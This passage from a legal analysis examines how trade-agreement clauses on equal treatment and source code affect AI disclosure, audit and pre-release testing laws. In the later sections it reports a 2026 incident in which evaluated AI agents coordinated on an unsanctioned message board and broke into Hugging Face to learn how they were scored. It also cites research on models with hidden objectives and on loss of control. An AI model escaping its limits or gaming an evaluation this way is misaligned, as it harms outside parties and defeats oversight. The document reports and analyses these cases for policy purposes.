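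The US government has taken up the argument. In February 2026, USTR named discrimination against American technology companies as a subject for new Section 301 investigations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). But its recent disputes with Canada have been about other matters. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) describes an industry request that targeted Canadian laws on streaming and online news, and policies that favour Canadian technology companies. White & Case's *Trump administration imposes 50% tariffs on certain Canadian products* (2026) reports that the findings of discrimination behind the 50% tariffs on some Canadian goods concerned dairy, vehicles and alcohol.

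The number of American companies that a rule covers is evidence of its effect, but it doesn't show why the government chose the threshold. The complaint is more convincing when the government has also left out services in which its own companies are strong, as the United States alleged France had done.

In November 2025, Representative Pramila Jayapal and 16 other members of Congress asked USTR to amend the USMCA to expressly allow size-based rules. They read Article 19.4 as forbidding any policy that has a greater effect on foreign companies, even if it applies equally to domestic ones. The cigarette decision suggests that a panel might not go so far, but their concern is reasonable because the article doesn't require a complainant to prove intent to discriminate.

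Their draft adapts wording from the US trade agreement with South Korea. It would forbid a government from treating products less favourably on the basis of their foreign origin or owner, or with the "predominant intent" of protecting domestic products. A footnote confirms that equal treatment doesn't breach the article merely because it affects foreign products differently. A complainant would therefore need evidence of purpose, such as the French officials' statements.

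The draft covers digital products such as games and software but excludes the "underlying platforms and services". This leaves a gap, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet may well be supplying a service. The members of Congress also asked USTR to delete the services chapter's ban on quotas, but they proposed no change to the equal-treatment promises in the services and investment chapters. The United States cited both chapters against the Canadian tax. To protect an AI law fully, the governments would have to add the same footnote to both.

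### A Canadian RAISE Act

Suppose Canada adopted a copy of the RAISE Act, including its registration requirement and $500 million revenue threshold, and the United States complained under the USMCA. Five American developers would have to publish safety frameworks. A Canadian developer with a comparable model but only $300 million in revenue would mainly have to publish basic facts and report incidents.

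With that Canadian company in the market, the United States could show that the only domestic competitor escaped the main duties while the leading American companies did not. If no Canadian company had trained a frontier model, the revenue threshold would favour nobody in Canada. The United States would then have to argue that frontier models compete with smaller Canadian ones, and its complaint would really be about the computation threshold.

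Canada would reply that American start-ups below the threshold were exempt too. It would add that the five developers already had to publish the same kind of framework in California, so publishing one in Canada hardly affected their ability to compete. This argument works well for the framework but less well for the fee. If large developers paid for the Canadian office, as they do in New York, American companies would pay the whole cost of an office that also handled their Canadian rival's incident reports.

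A panel could reasonably decide either way on these facts. If it found a breach, Canada would invoke the general exceptions, which cover the services and digital chapters but not the investment chapter. The exception for life and health fits the law's concern with mass casualties. For damage to property, Canada would probably have to rely on the public order exception and show that the threat was genuine and sufficiently serious.

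Canada would find it harder to defend the part of the law that caused the breach, the lighter treatment of smaller developers. It could argue that a new office with few staff should start with the companies whose models reach the most people. It could also point out that New York had chosen the same threshold, although most of the companies it covered there were American. New York's choice would be useful evidence that the threshold was not a disguised restriction on trade, but it would not show that revenue is a good measure of danger.

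Canada should not copy New York's exemptions word for word. The RAISE Act exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in New York, and a state-backed research consortium called Empire AI. If Canada exempted only universities in Canada, its law would explicitly treat American universities worse. An exemption for academic research in any country would avoid this.

### Would the alternatives protect as well?

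The United States might first propose voluntary disclosure, since the leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. New York's legislature found that not all developers provided consistent and sufficient information. Canada would need evidence beyond this finding, such as a comparison of published frameworks showing which risks each one left out. With that evidence, Canada should win this point, because a company could abandon a voluntary framework when it became inconvenient, whereas New York's RAISE Act lets the state seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

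Confidential filing would give the Canadian regulator the same information and reveal less to a developer's competitors. Whether it would protect people equally well depends on how Canada had defined the law's aim. If the law was meant to let outside researchers check developers' claims and let customers compare them, confidential filing would defeat much of that purpose. If Canada had mentioned only emergency response, publication would be difficult to justify. Incident reports would cause little dispute, because New York already exempts them from its public records law and Canada would have copied that rule.

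The best alternative the United States could propose is that Canada accept reports developers have already filed elsewhere. Both American laws already contain a version of this. The state office may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent or stricter, and a developer that follows them also satisfies the state's duty. Canada would therefore find it hard to argue that such a system is unworkable.

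A safety framework that a developer published in California would be just as useful to readers in Canada. Canada could accept it without losing protection, provided it covered the same risks and Canada could penalize the developer for failing to follow it. Incident reports are different because they are confidential and urgent. A report that reached California after 15 days would not protect Canadians as well as one that reached their own regulator within 72 hours.

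Canada also could not count on New York to pass on reports. The RAISE Act lets the state office send them to "other governmental entities", but it doesn't specify whether these include foreign governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that American states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Canada would need a separate arrangement to get access.

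A simpler solution is for the developer to send Canada a copy of its New York report at the same time as it files in New York. New York requires something similar of developers that report under a designated federal rule. Sending a copy would protect Canadians equally well at very little cost, so Canada would be wise to build it into the law from the start.

The United States could also propose that Canada drop the revenue threshold and pay for the office out of general taxation. Every frontier model developer, including the Canadian one, would then publish a framework. Canada could not argue that this would protect people less. It could object that the work might overwhelm a small company, but allowing smaller developers to publish a shorter framework would largely meet that objection.

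## Audits that need access to code, algorithms or model weights

A published safety framework sets out what a developer has promised to do. An outsider checking whether the developer keeps those promises may need internal records, the software or the model itself, and source-code clauses restrict some of that access. A law requiring audits is therefore easier to challenge than one requiring publication. How well a government could defend an audit law depends on who the auditor is, what the auditor may see and what triggers the audit.

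### Two audit laws

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's duties on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

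The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, but the act does not specifically require access to source code or model weights. Test records and internal policies would often be enough, though an auditor might have to inspect the software to confirm that a promised safeguard was running. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or removing materials. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

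The EU does not require yearly audits of general-purpose models, but it can demand much deeper access. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text), the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it has already gathered is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through an API, which lets outside software send queries to the model, or through other means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses.

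Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and tools to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

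The AI Act restricts access to code more tightly for high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment software. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national authorities full access to the documentation and the training and testing data they need for their tasks. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

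| | Illinois | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every year from 2028 | When other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | On a reasoned request for code |
| Who examines | A private auditor that the developer hires | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | National authorities |
| Deepest access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Code, as a last resort |
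| Main protection for secrets | The developer may require on-site review and ban copying | Confidentiality duties and security protocols for experts | Confidentiality duties for authorities |

In evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2024, Jones, Collins and colleagues, mostly academic specialists in law and trade policy, reported that the EU narrowed its plans while drafting the AI Act to keep them consistent with the source-code commitments in its trade agreements.

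### A yearly audit of recruitment software

Suppose Canada requires every AI system that ranks job applicants to pass a yearly audit. The developer hires a private auditor from a government-approved list and gives the auditor a copy of the source code and model weights. Nobody may sell or use the system in Canada without a current audit certificate. An American company sells a recruitment system built on a model it trained itself, and the United States complains under Article 19.16 of the USMCA.

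This law combines Illinois's yearly schedule with access as deep as the EU's, so it is harder to defend than either. It covers Canadian systems too. If it applied only to foreign-owned systems, it would also break Canada's promises of equal treatment, and the discrimination would probably defeat any defence under the general exceptions.

The certificate makes the breach easy to prove, because the developer must give access to its code before it can sell the product. Canada could avoid such a clear condition by making the audit a separate duty and fining developers that ignored it. Similarly, under Illinois's SB 315, a large developer cannot deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but it does not have to complete an audit before deployment.

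The United States would reply that a duty on everyone who sells a product is a condition of selling it, whatever the penalty. Canada's best answer is that the words "as a condition for" must limit the clause in some way. The EU and Japan left those words out of their agreement and so prohibited all demands for code. A moderate fine would fit Canada's argument better than daily penalties that would soon drive a company out of the market.

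Article 19.16 would still apply if Canada required developers to give their code to a private auditor instead of a ministry. The article forbids governments to require "access" to code and does not specify who must receive it. Letting the developer choose the auditor and negotiate the contract would not help Canada's case much, because the law would still force the developer to hire one.

### Are model weights source code or an algorithm?

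The USMCA does not define source code. Jones and colleagues describe it as the instructions a programmer gives a computer. Model weights are different because the training process sets them, not a programmer.

Weights also do not fit easily within the USMCA's definition of an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps. Weights are values, and the steps are in the program that multiplies and adds them. Article 19.16 protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and developers normally store weights in separate files.

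The broader reading is defensible. Jones and colleagues understand from computer scientists that the field has no settled definition of source code, and that people often use "code" for machine learning models too. They warn that a panel might reasonably extend the term to algorithms, training data and datasets. The United States could add that programmers wrote the rules for ranking applicants into the code of older software, whereas a modern system learns them and stores them in its weights. It could argue that a clause protecting only the code would therefore miss the most valuable part of the product.

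That is a good reason to renegotiate the clause, but it does not change what the clause covers. The EU's regulation lists source code and model weights separately, which suggests that lawmakers do not ordinarily treat one as part of the other. The CCIA, an industry association, also named "source code, algorithms, model weights and training data" as separate items in a comment to USTR. Neither example is conclusive, because drafters may list overlapping terms as a precaution, but weights alone probably fall outside Article 19.16.

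Canada could use this gap by dropping its demand for code. The developer could run the model on its own computers and give the auditor tools to examine the weights and the model's internal calculations, so the auditor would not have to read the code. If Canada still demanded the code, the law would breach the clause whether or not the clause covered weights.

Jones and colleagues also worry that if "source code" included the outward-facing code of an API, a government might breach the clause by requiring the access that auditors need for even the simplest tests. That reading seems too broad for the USMCA, because a person can send queries through an API without seeing the source code behind it. The United States would also find it awkward to argue for that reading, because it would want to propose testing by query as a less restrictive alternative.

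### Does the carve-out cover a routine audit?

The dispute over yearly audits is mainly about the word "specific" in the carve-out for regulators, which covers a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding".

On the narrow reading, a regulator can require access to code only if it is already investigating a particular company or problem. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky take this view in a letter of 22 July 2026 (Rep. Schakowsky's office, 2026), writing that the clause forbids governments to require code "outside of open investigations". Jones and colleagues cite criticism that American agreements allow access only case by case, which leaves no room for checks before a product goes on sale. Trew warned in *Digital trade, worker rights and privacy* (2024) that the clause could impede AI regulation and prevent governments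 from addressing discriminatory algorithms.

These writers want to change or remove the clause, so they have a reason to emphasize how much it forbids. The United States could still cite later treaties to support their reading. The UK–Ukraine digital trade agreement allows governments to obtain code "in furtherance of" an investigation, inspection or examination, and omits the word "specific". Jones and colleagues read that text as allowing checks before and after a product goes on sale. The comparison has limited weight because neither the United Kingdom nor Ukraine negotiated the USMCA.

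Canada would argue for a broader reading based on the other words in the list. Inspections and examinations are often routine. A food inspector visits restaurants that nobody has complained about, and a bank examiner reviews healthy banks. If the carve-out required suspicion, "investigation" and "enforcement action" would cover most of what regulators could do, and "inspection" and "examination" would add little. On this view, an examination is specific if it concerns an identified product and has a defined purpose, even if the regulator repeats it every year.

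Canada's reading is reasonable, but the law in the example does not fit it well. A statute that automatically requires every developer to hand over code leaves the regulator nothing to decide about a particular system. Canada would have a better case if the regulator issued an order each year that named the system, the questions the regulator wanted to answer and the parts of the code it needed. If every company received an identical order, the orders would still look like a general requirement.

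### Is a private auditor a regulatory body?

The carve-out refers to making code available "to the regulatory body", and in ordinary language a private audit firm is not one. Newer agreements add conformity assessment bodies to those who may receive code, which suggests that negotiators did not think "regulatory body" already covered them. But Jones and colleagues note that the UK–Ukraine agreement leaves "designated conformity assessment body" undefined, so it is still unclear whether private AI auditors qualify.

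Canada could argue that regulators often work through outside experts and that the carve-out covers the task, whoever performs it. The argument is most convincing where the government appoints the experts and receives their findings, as the European Commission does when experts evaluate a model on its behalf. It is least convincing for an arrangement like Illinois's, where the developer selects and pays the auditor and sends the state a redacted report.

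According to DLA Piper (2026), a discussion draft of a US federal "Great American AI Act" would have the government license and oversee independent verification organizations, which AI developers would then hire as their auditors. A licence would give the government some control over the auditors but would not make them regulators.

The Canadian law resembles the federal draft, so this part of Canada's defence would probably fail. Canada could fix the problem fairly easily. The regulator could order the developer to make the code available to the regulator itself, then appoint an auditor to examine it under its supervision. Developers could still pay for the audit through a fee, as long as they did not choose the auditor.

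### Running the general exceptions

If the carve-out does not apply, Canada has to rely on the general exceptions. For recruitment software, the natural choice is the exception for enforcing other laws, since Canadian law already forbids employers from rejecting people because of their race or sex. Canada could also plead public morals, because equal treatment at work is plausibly one of the country's standards of right and wrong. Public order is a weaker choice because it requires a serious threat.

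The exception for life and health would not help with recruitment software, but it would help if Canada extended the law to systems that diagnose patients. A fault in such a system could delay treatment for thousands of people, and the audit might also help enforce medical device safety laws.

Some specialists expect the general exceptions to justify only occasional demands for code. Mitchell, Let and Tang, quoted by Jones and colleagues, advise regulators to limit disclosure to "exceptional situations" in which an AI system poses a high risk to public morals, public order, or life or health. This advice leaves out the exception for enforcing other laws, which does not mention high risk. Even so, regulators would struggle to justify demanding every developer's code every year as necessary under any of the exceptions. Jones and colleagues conclude that governments should rewrite the clauses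 instead of relying on the exceptions.

Canada's main difficulty would be in ruling out alternatives. It would have to show that auditors who see the code and weights find problems that auditors without that access would miss, and that no less intrusive arrangement would protect applicants equally well.

### What auditors find with and without internal access

Researchers distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send queries to the system and study the answers. White-box access adds access to the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

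Jones and colleagues think more access clearly allows a more thorough assessment. They warn that a weak black-box audit can do harm by giving regulators and the public unjustified confidence in a system. Much of their evidence comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. That paper draws on a wide range of technical research but does not compare two groups of auditors on the same task.

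The United States would quote another concession by Jones and colleagues, that nobody could yet determine what effective audits of the largest models would look like or how much disclosure they would require.

A 2025 experiment came closer to the comparison a panel would want. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. This supports Canada's argument for deeper access, but not necessarily for access to weights, because the training data may have been the main reason the three teams succeeded. Four teams are also too few to show how often a query-only audit would fail.

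A larger test in 2026 gave some support to the view that auditors may not need internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models did not disclose when asked. An automated investigator tried to uncover the behaviours with different tools. Tools that examined the inside of a model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only queried it. Human auditors might use internal access more effectively, and commercial products may have problems that researchers would not think to plant.

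Neither experiment concerned recruitment software, which a regulator can test for discrimination by submitting thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of the applicant's sex or race. If the system consistently scores the women lower, the regulator has found the problem without seeing any code. Internal access would be more useful for explaining the result, finding bias that appears only in rare combinations of circumstances, and checking whether a fix had removed the bias or only hidden it from the test.

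### Would a less intrusive audit protect as well?

The United States would probably first propose query-only audits. This proposal might succeed if Canada had described its aim as detecting unequal treatment of applicants, because matched applications measure exactly that. Canada would have a stronger answer if its aim included finding the cause of unequal treatment and confirming that it had been fixed. It would need examples of recruitment systems that passed a query test but turned out to discriminate, and evidence that an auditor with internal access could have found the fault.

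Software can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The case shows why a regulator may not want to rely on a standard test, but it does not prove that the regulator needs code, because outside researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The United States could similarly suggest that Canada's auditors vary their queries and test the system as employers use it.

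Letting developers test their own models would be a weaker alternative. A company has an interest in a good result, and Jones and colleagues report that developers already often decide the scope of outside evaluations of their models. Self-testing would be more reliable if the regulator wrote the tests, kept the questions secret until the day of the test and watched the company run them. Even then, the regulator would learn only the answers to its prepared questions, whereas an auditor with access could investigate unexpected findings.

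Supervised access on the developer's premises would let an auditor read the code and examine the weights without taking a copy. Requiring it as a condition of sale would still breach Article 19.16, but the United States could propose it anyway. Under the case law that the Appellate Body followed in *Korea–Beef*, a government with no fully consistent alternative is expected to choose the available measure that is least inconsistent with the treaty. Illinois already allows developers to impose such restrictions, so Canada would find it hard to argue that they are impractical.

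On-site review can reduce protection because a developer that watches the auditors can learn what they test and prepare for the next audit. This is presumably why the EU's regulation lets the Commission turn off logging. Canada could answer the American proposal by accepting on-site review but requiring a private room and computers that the developer cannot monitor. Canada would find it much harder to justify taking copies off-site, unless the tests needed equipment that the developer could not provide.

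The alternative that most threatens Canada's defence is the staged access in Article 74 of the AI Act. The auditor would start with queries, documents and data, and ask for code only if these left an important question unanswered. Canada would lose little protection, since auditors could still get the code whenever they needed it. Canada could object that the extra stage takes time, but it could address the delay by setting short deadlines and keeping the system off the market until the auditor had finished.

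The original law would therefore probably fail the necessity test, because it demands copies of all the code every year whether or not the auditor needs them. A staged audit would have a good chance of passing. It would also help Canada with the carve-out, because a request for particular code to answer a question that earlier tests left open looks much more like a "specific examination". If the regulator made the request, Canada might not need the general exceptions.

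### The same audit under the CPTPP and the EU–UK agreement

If Japan brought the complaint under the CPTPP, the first issue would be whether the recruitment system was mass-market software. A standard product that thousands of employers buy probably is. The CPTPP clause does not mention algorithms, so Japan's argument that the clause covers model weights would be even weaker than the United States' argument.

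If the clause applied, Canada would have no regulator carve-out, so it would have to argue that the audit was not a condition of sale or use, or rely on the general exceptions. Japan could then propose an alternative based on the CPTPP's permission to order changes to source code. A regulator could test the system through queries, order the developer to correct any discrimination and repeat the tests, without seeing the code. Jones and colleagues advise the United Kingdom to try to renegotiate older clauses like this one, for instance during a review of the CPTPP.

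If the United Kingdom adopted the Canadian law, the EU could complain under the EU–UK agreement on behalf of a French developer. Replacing the certificate with a fine would not help the British government, because Article 207 is not limited to conditions of sale. The article's exception for online safety regulators might not help either, since unfairly rejecting a job applicant is not an obvious threat to public safety. The government would probably need the general exceptions and would face the same alternatives as Canada.

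The EU would argue that the United Kingdom should demand the code of recruitment software only after other checks had failed, as Article 74 of the AI Act requires of the EU's own authorities. It could hardly argue that regulators never need the code, since the Act lets those authorities obtain it.

### The 2026 argument over changing the clause

Source-code clauses began as a response to governments that made foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024) describes the "forced transfer" of software and source code as among the practices the United States sought to end through the Trans-Pacific Partnership and later agreements. The Biden administration stopped supporting such clauses in WTO talks in October 2023, to keep its freedom to regulate AI. New Zealand has also stopped negotiating them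 since the Waitangi Tribunal criticized the CPTPP, according to Jones and colleagues.

The USMCA's joint review has revived the argument. In their July 2026 letter to the US Trade Representative, Warren and Schakowsky asked for any revised agreement to "eliminate source code secrecy provisions". They argued that the clause goes far beyond what companies need to prevent intellectual property theft, and makes it harder for governments to examine AI systems before they cause harm. The USMCA leaves governments free to demand code during investigations if their own laws allow it, but does not itself require disclosure. Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026) wrongly described the agreement as requiring disclosure of AI model details during investigations.

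The letter overstates the effect on American regulators when it says source-code protections make it "virtually impossible" for authorities at home and abroad to hold technology companies accountable for AI. Illinois can demand an American developer's code without breaching Article 19.16, which protects only foreign-owned software. The article does constrain Canada and Mexico, because so much of the AI software in those countries is American.

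Industry groups want more protection. In October 2025, the CCIA told USTR that forced disclosure of code, algorithms, weights and training data was among the "threats to the cross-border supply of AI services", Reuters reported. In its comments for the USMCA review that November, the CCIA asked for an AI annex that would prohibit governments from requiring developers to disclose the inner workings of their systems as a condition of entering the market, according to Policy Options (2026). The request suggests that the industry doubts that the existing clause covers weights.

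The groups' concern about theft is understandable, because a company can lose trade secret protection once the secret becomes public. Weights are especially sensitive because whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. In another October 2025 comment, a telecommunications industry association urged USTR to resist efforts "by China and others" to mandate disclosure of source code.

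ITIF, a think tank, told USTR that American technology companies depend on source-code protection to expand abroad. It listed forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft among China's unfair practices, and complained that the USMCA's exclusion of government procurement weakens the protection of code. But its intellectual property complaints about Canada and Mexico concern counterfeit goods, piracy and patents, not regulators leaking software. ITIF's points are good arguments for strict confidentiality in audits, but weaker arguments for banning audits by a government that can keep secrets.

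Jones and colleagues doubt that source-code clauses do much to prevent theft, because the governments that force companies to disclose code have not signed agreements containing them. They add that a company cannot enforce such a clause itself, but it can often sue under domestic law if someone misuses its trade secrets. However, a lawsuit may come too late to recover a stolen model, and it depends on courts being willing to rule against their own government.

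Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* argues against the CCIA's proposal on the grounds that auditors' access to information about weights can be essential for finding security flaws, checking safety claims and detecting dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone. The research on hidden objectives gives this argument some support, but it does not show that auditors always need the weights.

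None of the three governments appears to have published a proposal on the subject. The trade tracker *Digital Trade*, last updated on 18 October 2026, reported no change to the clause and no formal text on weights, but noted that interested groups might seek a side letter to clarify how the clause treats weights and auditors' access. Canada has also been considering new rules, and held a public consultation on AI transparency from July to September 2026 that covered serious incidents and the monitoring of AI agents. In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, Appleton sees tension between a Canadian commitment to evaluate AI models and the USMCA's rules on data flows and intellectual property.

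Removing Article 19.16 would free Canada to require the yearly audit in the example, subject to its equal-treatment and other trade commitments. The CCIA's annex would restrict Canada further and could close the gap that now lets an auditor examine weights without reading code. As a compromise for governments that want to keep a source code clause, Jones and colleagues propose defining source code narrowly, stating that APIs are not covered, and protecting assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator. Under that wording, Canada could use private auditors if they worked for the regulator, but an auditor working only for the developer might still fall outside the exemption.

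## Safety testing and approval before a frontier model is released

Disclosure and audit laws mostly let a developer release a model without asking permission. A law that requires government testing before release restricts trade more, because it delays every model it covers and may keep some off the market. To defend such a law, a government would need evidence about dangers that have rarely caused serious harm so far, and would have to show that its tests can detect them.

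The United Kingdom belongs to the CPTPP, and its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models with developers' consent. Suppose Parliament passes a law that bars the release in Britain of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until the institute has tested it. The institute may refuse permission only if the model exceeds published limits on how much it can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or on how readily it evades human control. A Japanese developer waits four months for its model to be tested, and Japan complains under the CPTPP.

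### Real laws and proposals

Britain has no such law, though some of its politicians want one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, require safety evidence before release and halt a deployment. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a testing law the next day, warning that unilateral rules could cut Britain off from technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

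US federal proposals go further than the state laws on transparency and audits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block certain unsafe models, though they had published no text. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* analyses the FRONTIER Act, a bill that combines reporting duties with an emergency authority.

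| Rule or proposal | Models covered | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical British law | More than 10²⁶ operations | No release before a government test; the institute may refuse permission |
| US Senate draft | Those with the most advanced capabilities | The government may block an unsafe model; the developer may go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Those posing an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | A judge may block release at the government's request |
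| FRONTIER Act bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | Reports from all developers, yearly audits of large ones, emergency authority |
| EU AI Act | Presumed "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; no prior approval, but the Commission may later restrict or recall a model |

The hypothetical law requires a developer to wait for government approval before releasing a model, whereas the American drafts and the AI Act generally allow release unless the government intervenes. Japan would cite this difference when proposing less restrictive alternatives.

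### Which promises the law might break

Japan would probably begin with the CPTPP's services chapter, which forbids quotas on service suppliers and on the quantity of services they provide. The Appellate Body treated the American ban on remote gambling as a quota of zero, but a test that any safe model can pass sets a quality standard without capping the number of models. Japan would have a better argument if the institute could test only six models a year, because that would limit how many could enter the market.

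The delay itself is easier to challenge. If a government requires authorization to supply a service, the chapter obliges it to decide within a reasonable time. It must also administer general rules on services reasonably, objectively and impartially. An unexplained four-month delay might break these duties. Article VI of the GATS contains similar duties, and *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* warns that very onerous technical standards for digital services could violate them. Britain could avoid much of this risk by setting a deadline for each stage of testing and giving reasons for any extension.

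Product-standard rules apply if the model is part of a good, such as a household robot that runs it offline. Access through a website is probably a service. Downloaded software is harder to classify, and a footnote in the CPTPP's *Exceptions and General Provisions* deliberately leaves open whether a digital product is a good or a service. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) notes that the WTO committee on technical barriers has been discussing the regulation of digital products, including AI, so the question is no longer only theoretical.

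The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade contains the necessity rule that Australia's tobacco packaging had to satisfy. It also requires governments to accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign tests give equivalent assurance. The CPTPP's chapter on technical barriers lets a government reserve the testing of a specific product for its own public bodies. Britain could therefore insist that its institute test robots, but it would still have to explain why the tests were so long and intrusive.

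Whether a government can rely on the general exceptions depends on where the case is brought. At the WTO, they do not excuse a breach of the technical barriers agreement, but the CPTPP applies all of Article XX of the GATT to its chapter on technical barriers. Japan could not bring a CPTPP case that relied only on the WTO provisions the chapter imports, so it would have to take such a claim to the WTO.

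The institute's testing methods could cause further breaches. If the institute made developers run their models on servers in Britain, the law might conflict with the CPTPP's ban on requiring local servers. Demanding source code would raise the same problems as a code audit. The institute can avoid both problems by testing the model through the developer's own servers, with deeper access where a test needs it.

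Most frontier developers are American, and the United States could complain only under WTO agreements. Britain's GATS commitments on computer services date from its membership of the EU, and the two governments would argue about whether those commitments cover access to a general-purpose model. If testing were prompt and the rules treated everyone equally, Britain might not breach either agreement, in which case it would not need an exception. The rest of this example assumes that Japan has proved a breach.

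### Matching each danger to an aim

Biological misuse fits the exception for life and health best. A model that helped someone spread a dangerous pathogen would threaten what the exception protects, and Britain would not have to prove that the threat was "genuine and sufficiently serious", because the footnote that sets this test applies only to the public order exception.

Cyberattacks are more varied. An attack that shuts down hospitals endangers patients, but one that empties bank accounts mostly does not threaten life or health. Britain would need the public order exception for attacks on bank accounts, and would have a good case if they could disrupt payments across the country. Ordinary online fraud would be a weaker basis for a law that covers only the most powerful models.

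Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Because this does not by itself harm anyone's health, Britain would have to explain how it could lead to harm, for example if the system disabled a power grid, and offer evidence for each step. The public order exception may fit this danger better, since keeping control of essential services is plausibly a fundamental interest of society.

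The GATS footnote does not expressly require a threat to have already caused serious harm, though Japan might argue that a threat cannot be genuine until it has. A 2004 EU directive on the free movement of citizens requires a threat to be "genuine, present and sufficiently serious", and the footnote has no equivalent of "present". The comparison is only suggestive, because the directive came a decade after the GATS. Britain would be safer with evidence that the danger had already begun to appear.

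### The evidence of danger

Some of that evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

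The incident helps Britain more than a forecast would because it happened and outsiders investigated it. The agents escaped the limits their developer had set and entered another company's systems. Japan would reply that nobody died, that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and that curiosity about a score is very different from an attempt to seize power. A panel could reasonably find the threat genuine but want more evidence that it was serious enough.

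Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) gave a broader but more cautious warning in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute believes that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but remains "highly uncertain". Japan would quote the uncertainty. Britain could reply that a government deciding whether to require tests needs to know about serious possibilities as well as probable outcomes.

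Burnham also told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This is good evidence that criminals use AI, but weaker evidence for this law. Britain would have to show how many of the attacks relied on models above the threshold, and whether testing before release could have made those models less useful to the attackers.

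Britain could cite developers' own statements as evidence that AI may help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. A complainant would find it hard to call the danger imaginary when companies spend money guarding against it. However, Anthropic had not shown that the model provided this help.

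Experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Many gave far lower or higher figures.

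Disagreement among experts would not defeat the defence. In the dispute over France's asbestos ban, the Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view from qualified and respected sources. But scientists already knew that asbestos caused cancer, and the parties disagreed mainly about particular products and safeguards. Experts still disagree about whether a catastrophic loss of control over AI is plausible at all. Britain would therefore have its strongest case on biological misuse and cyberattacks, where it is easier to trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

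### Can testing reduce the danger?

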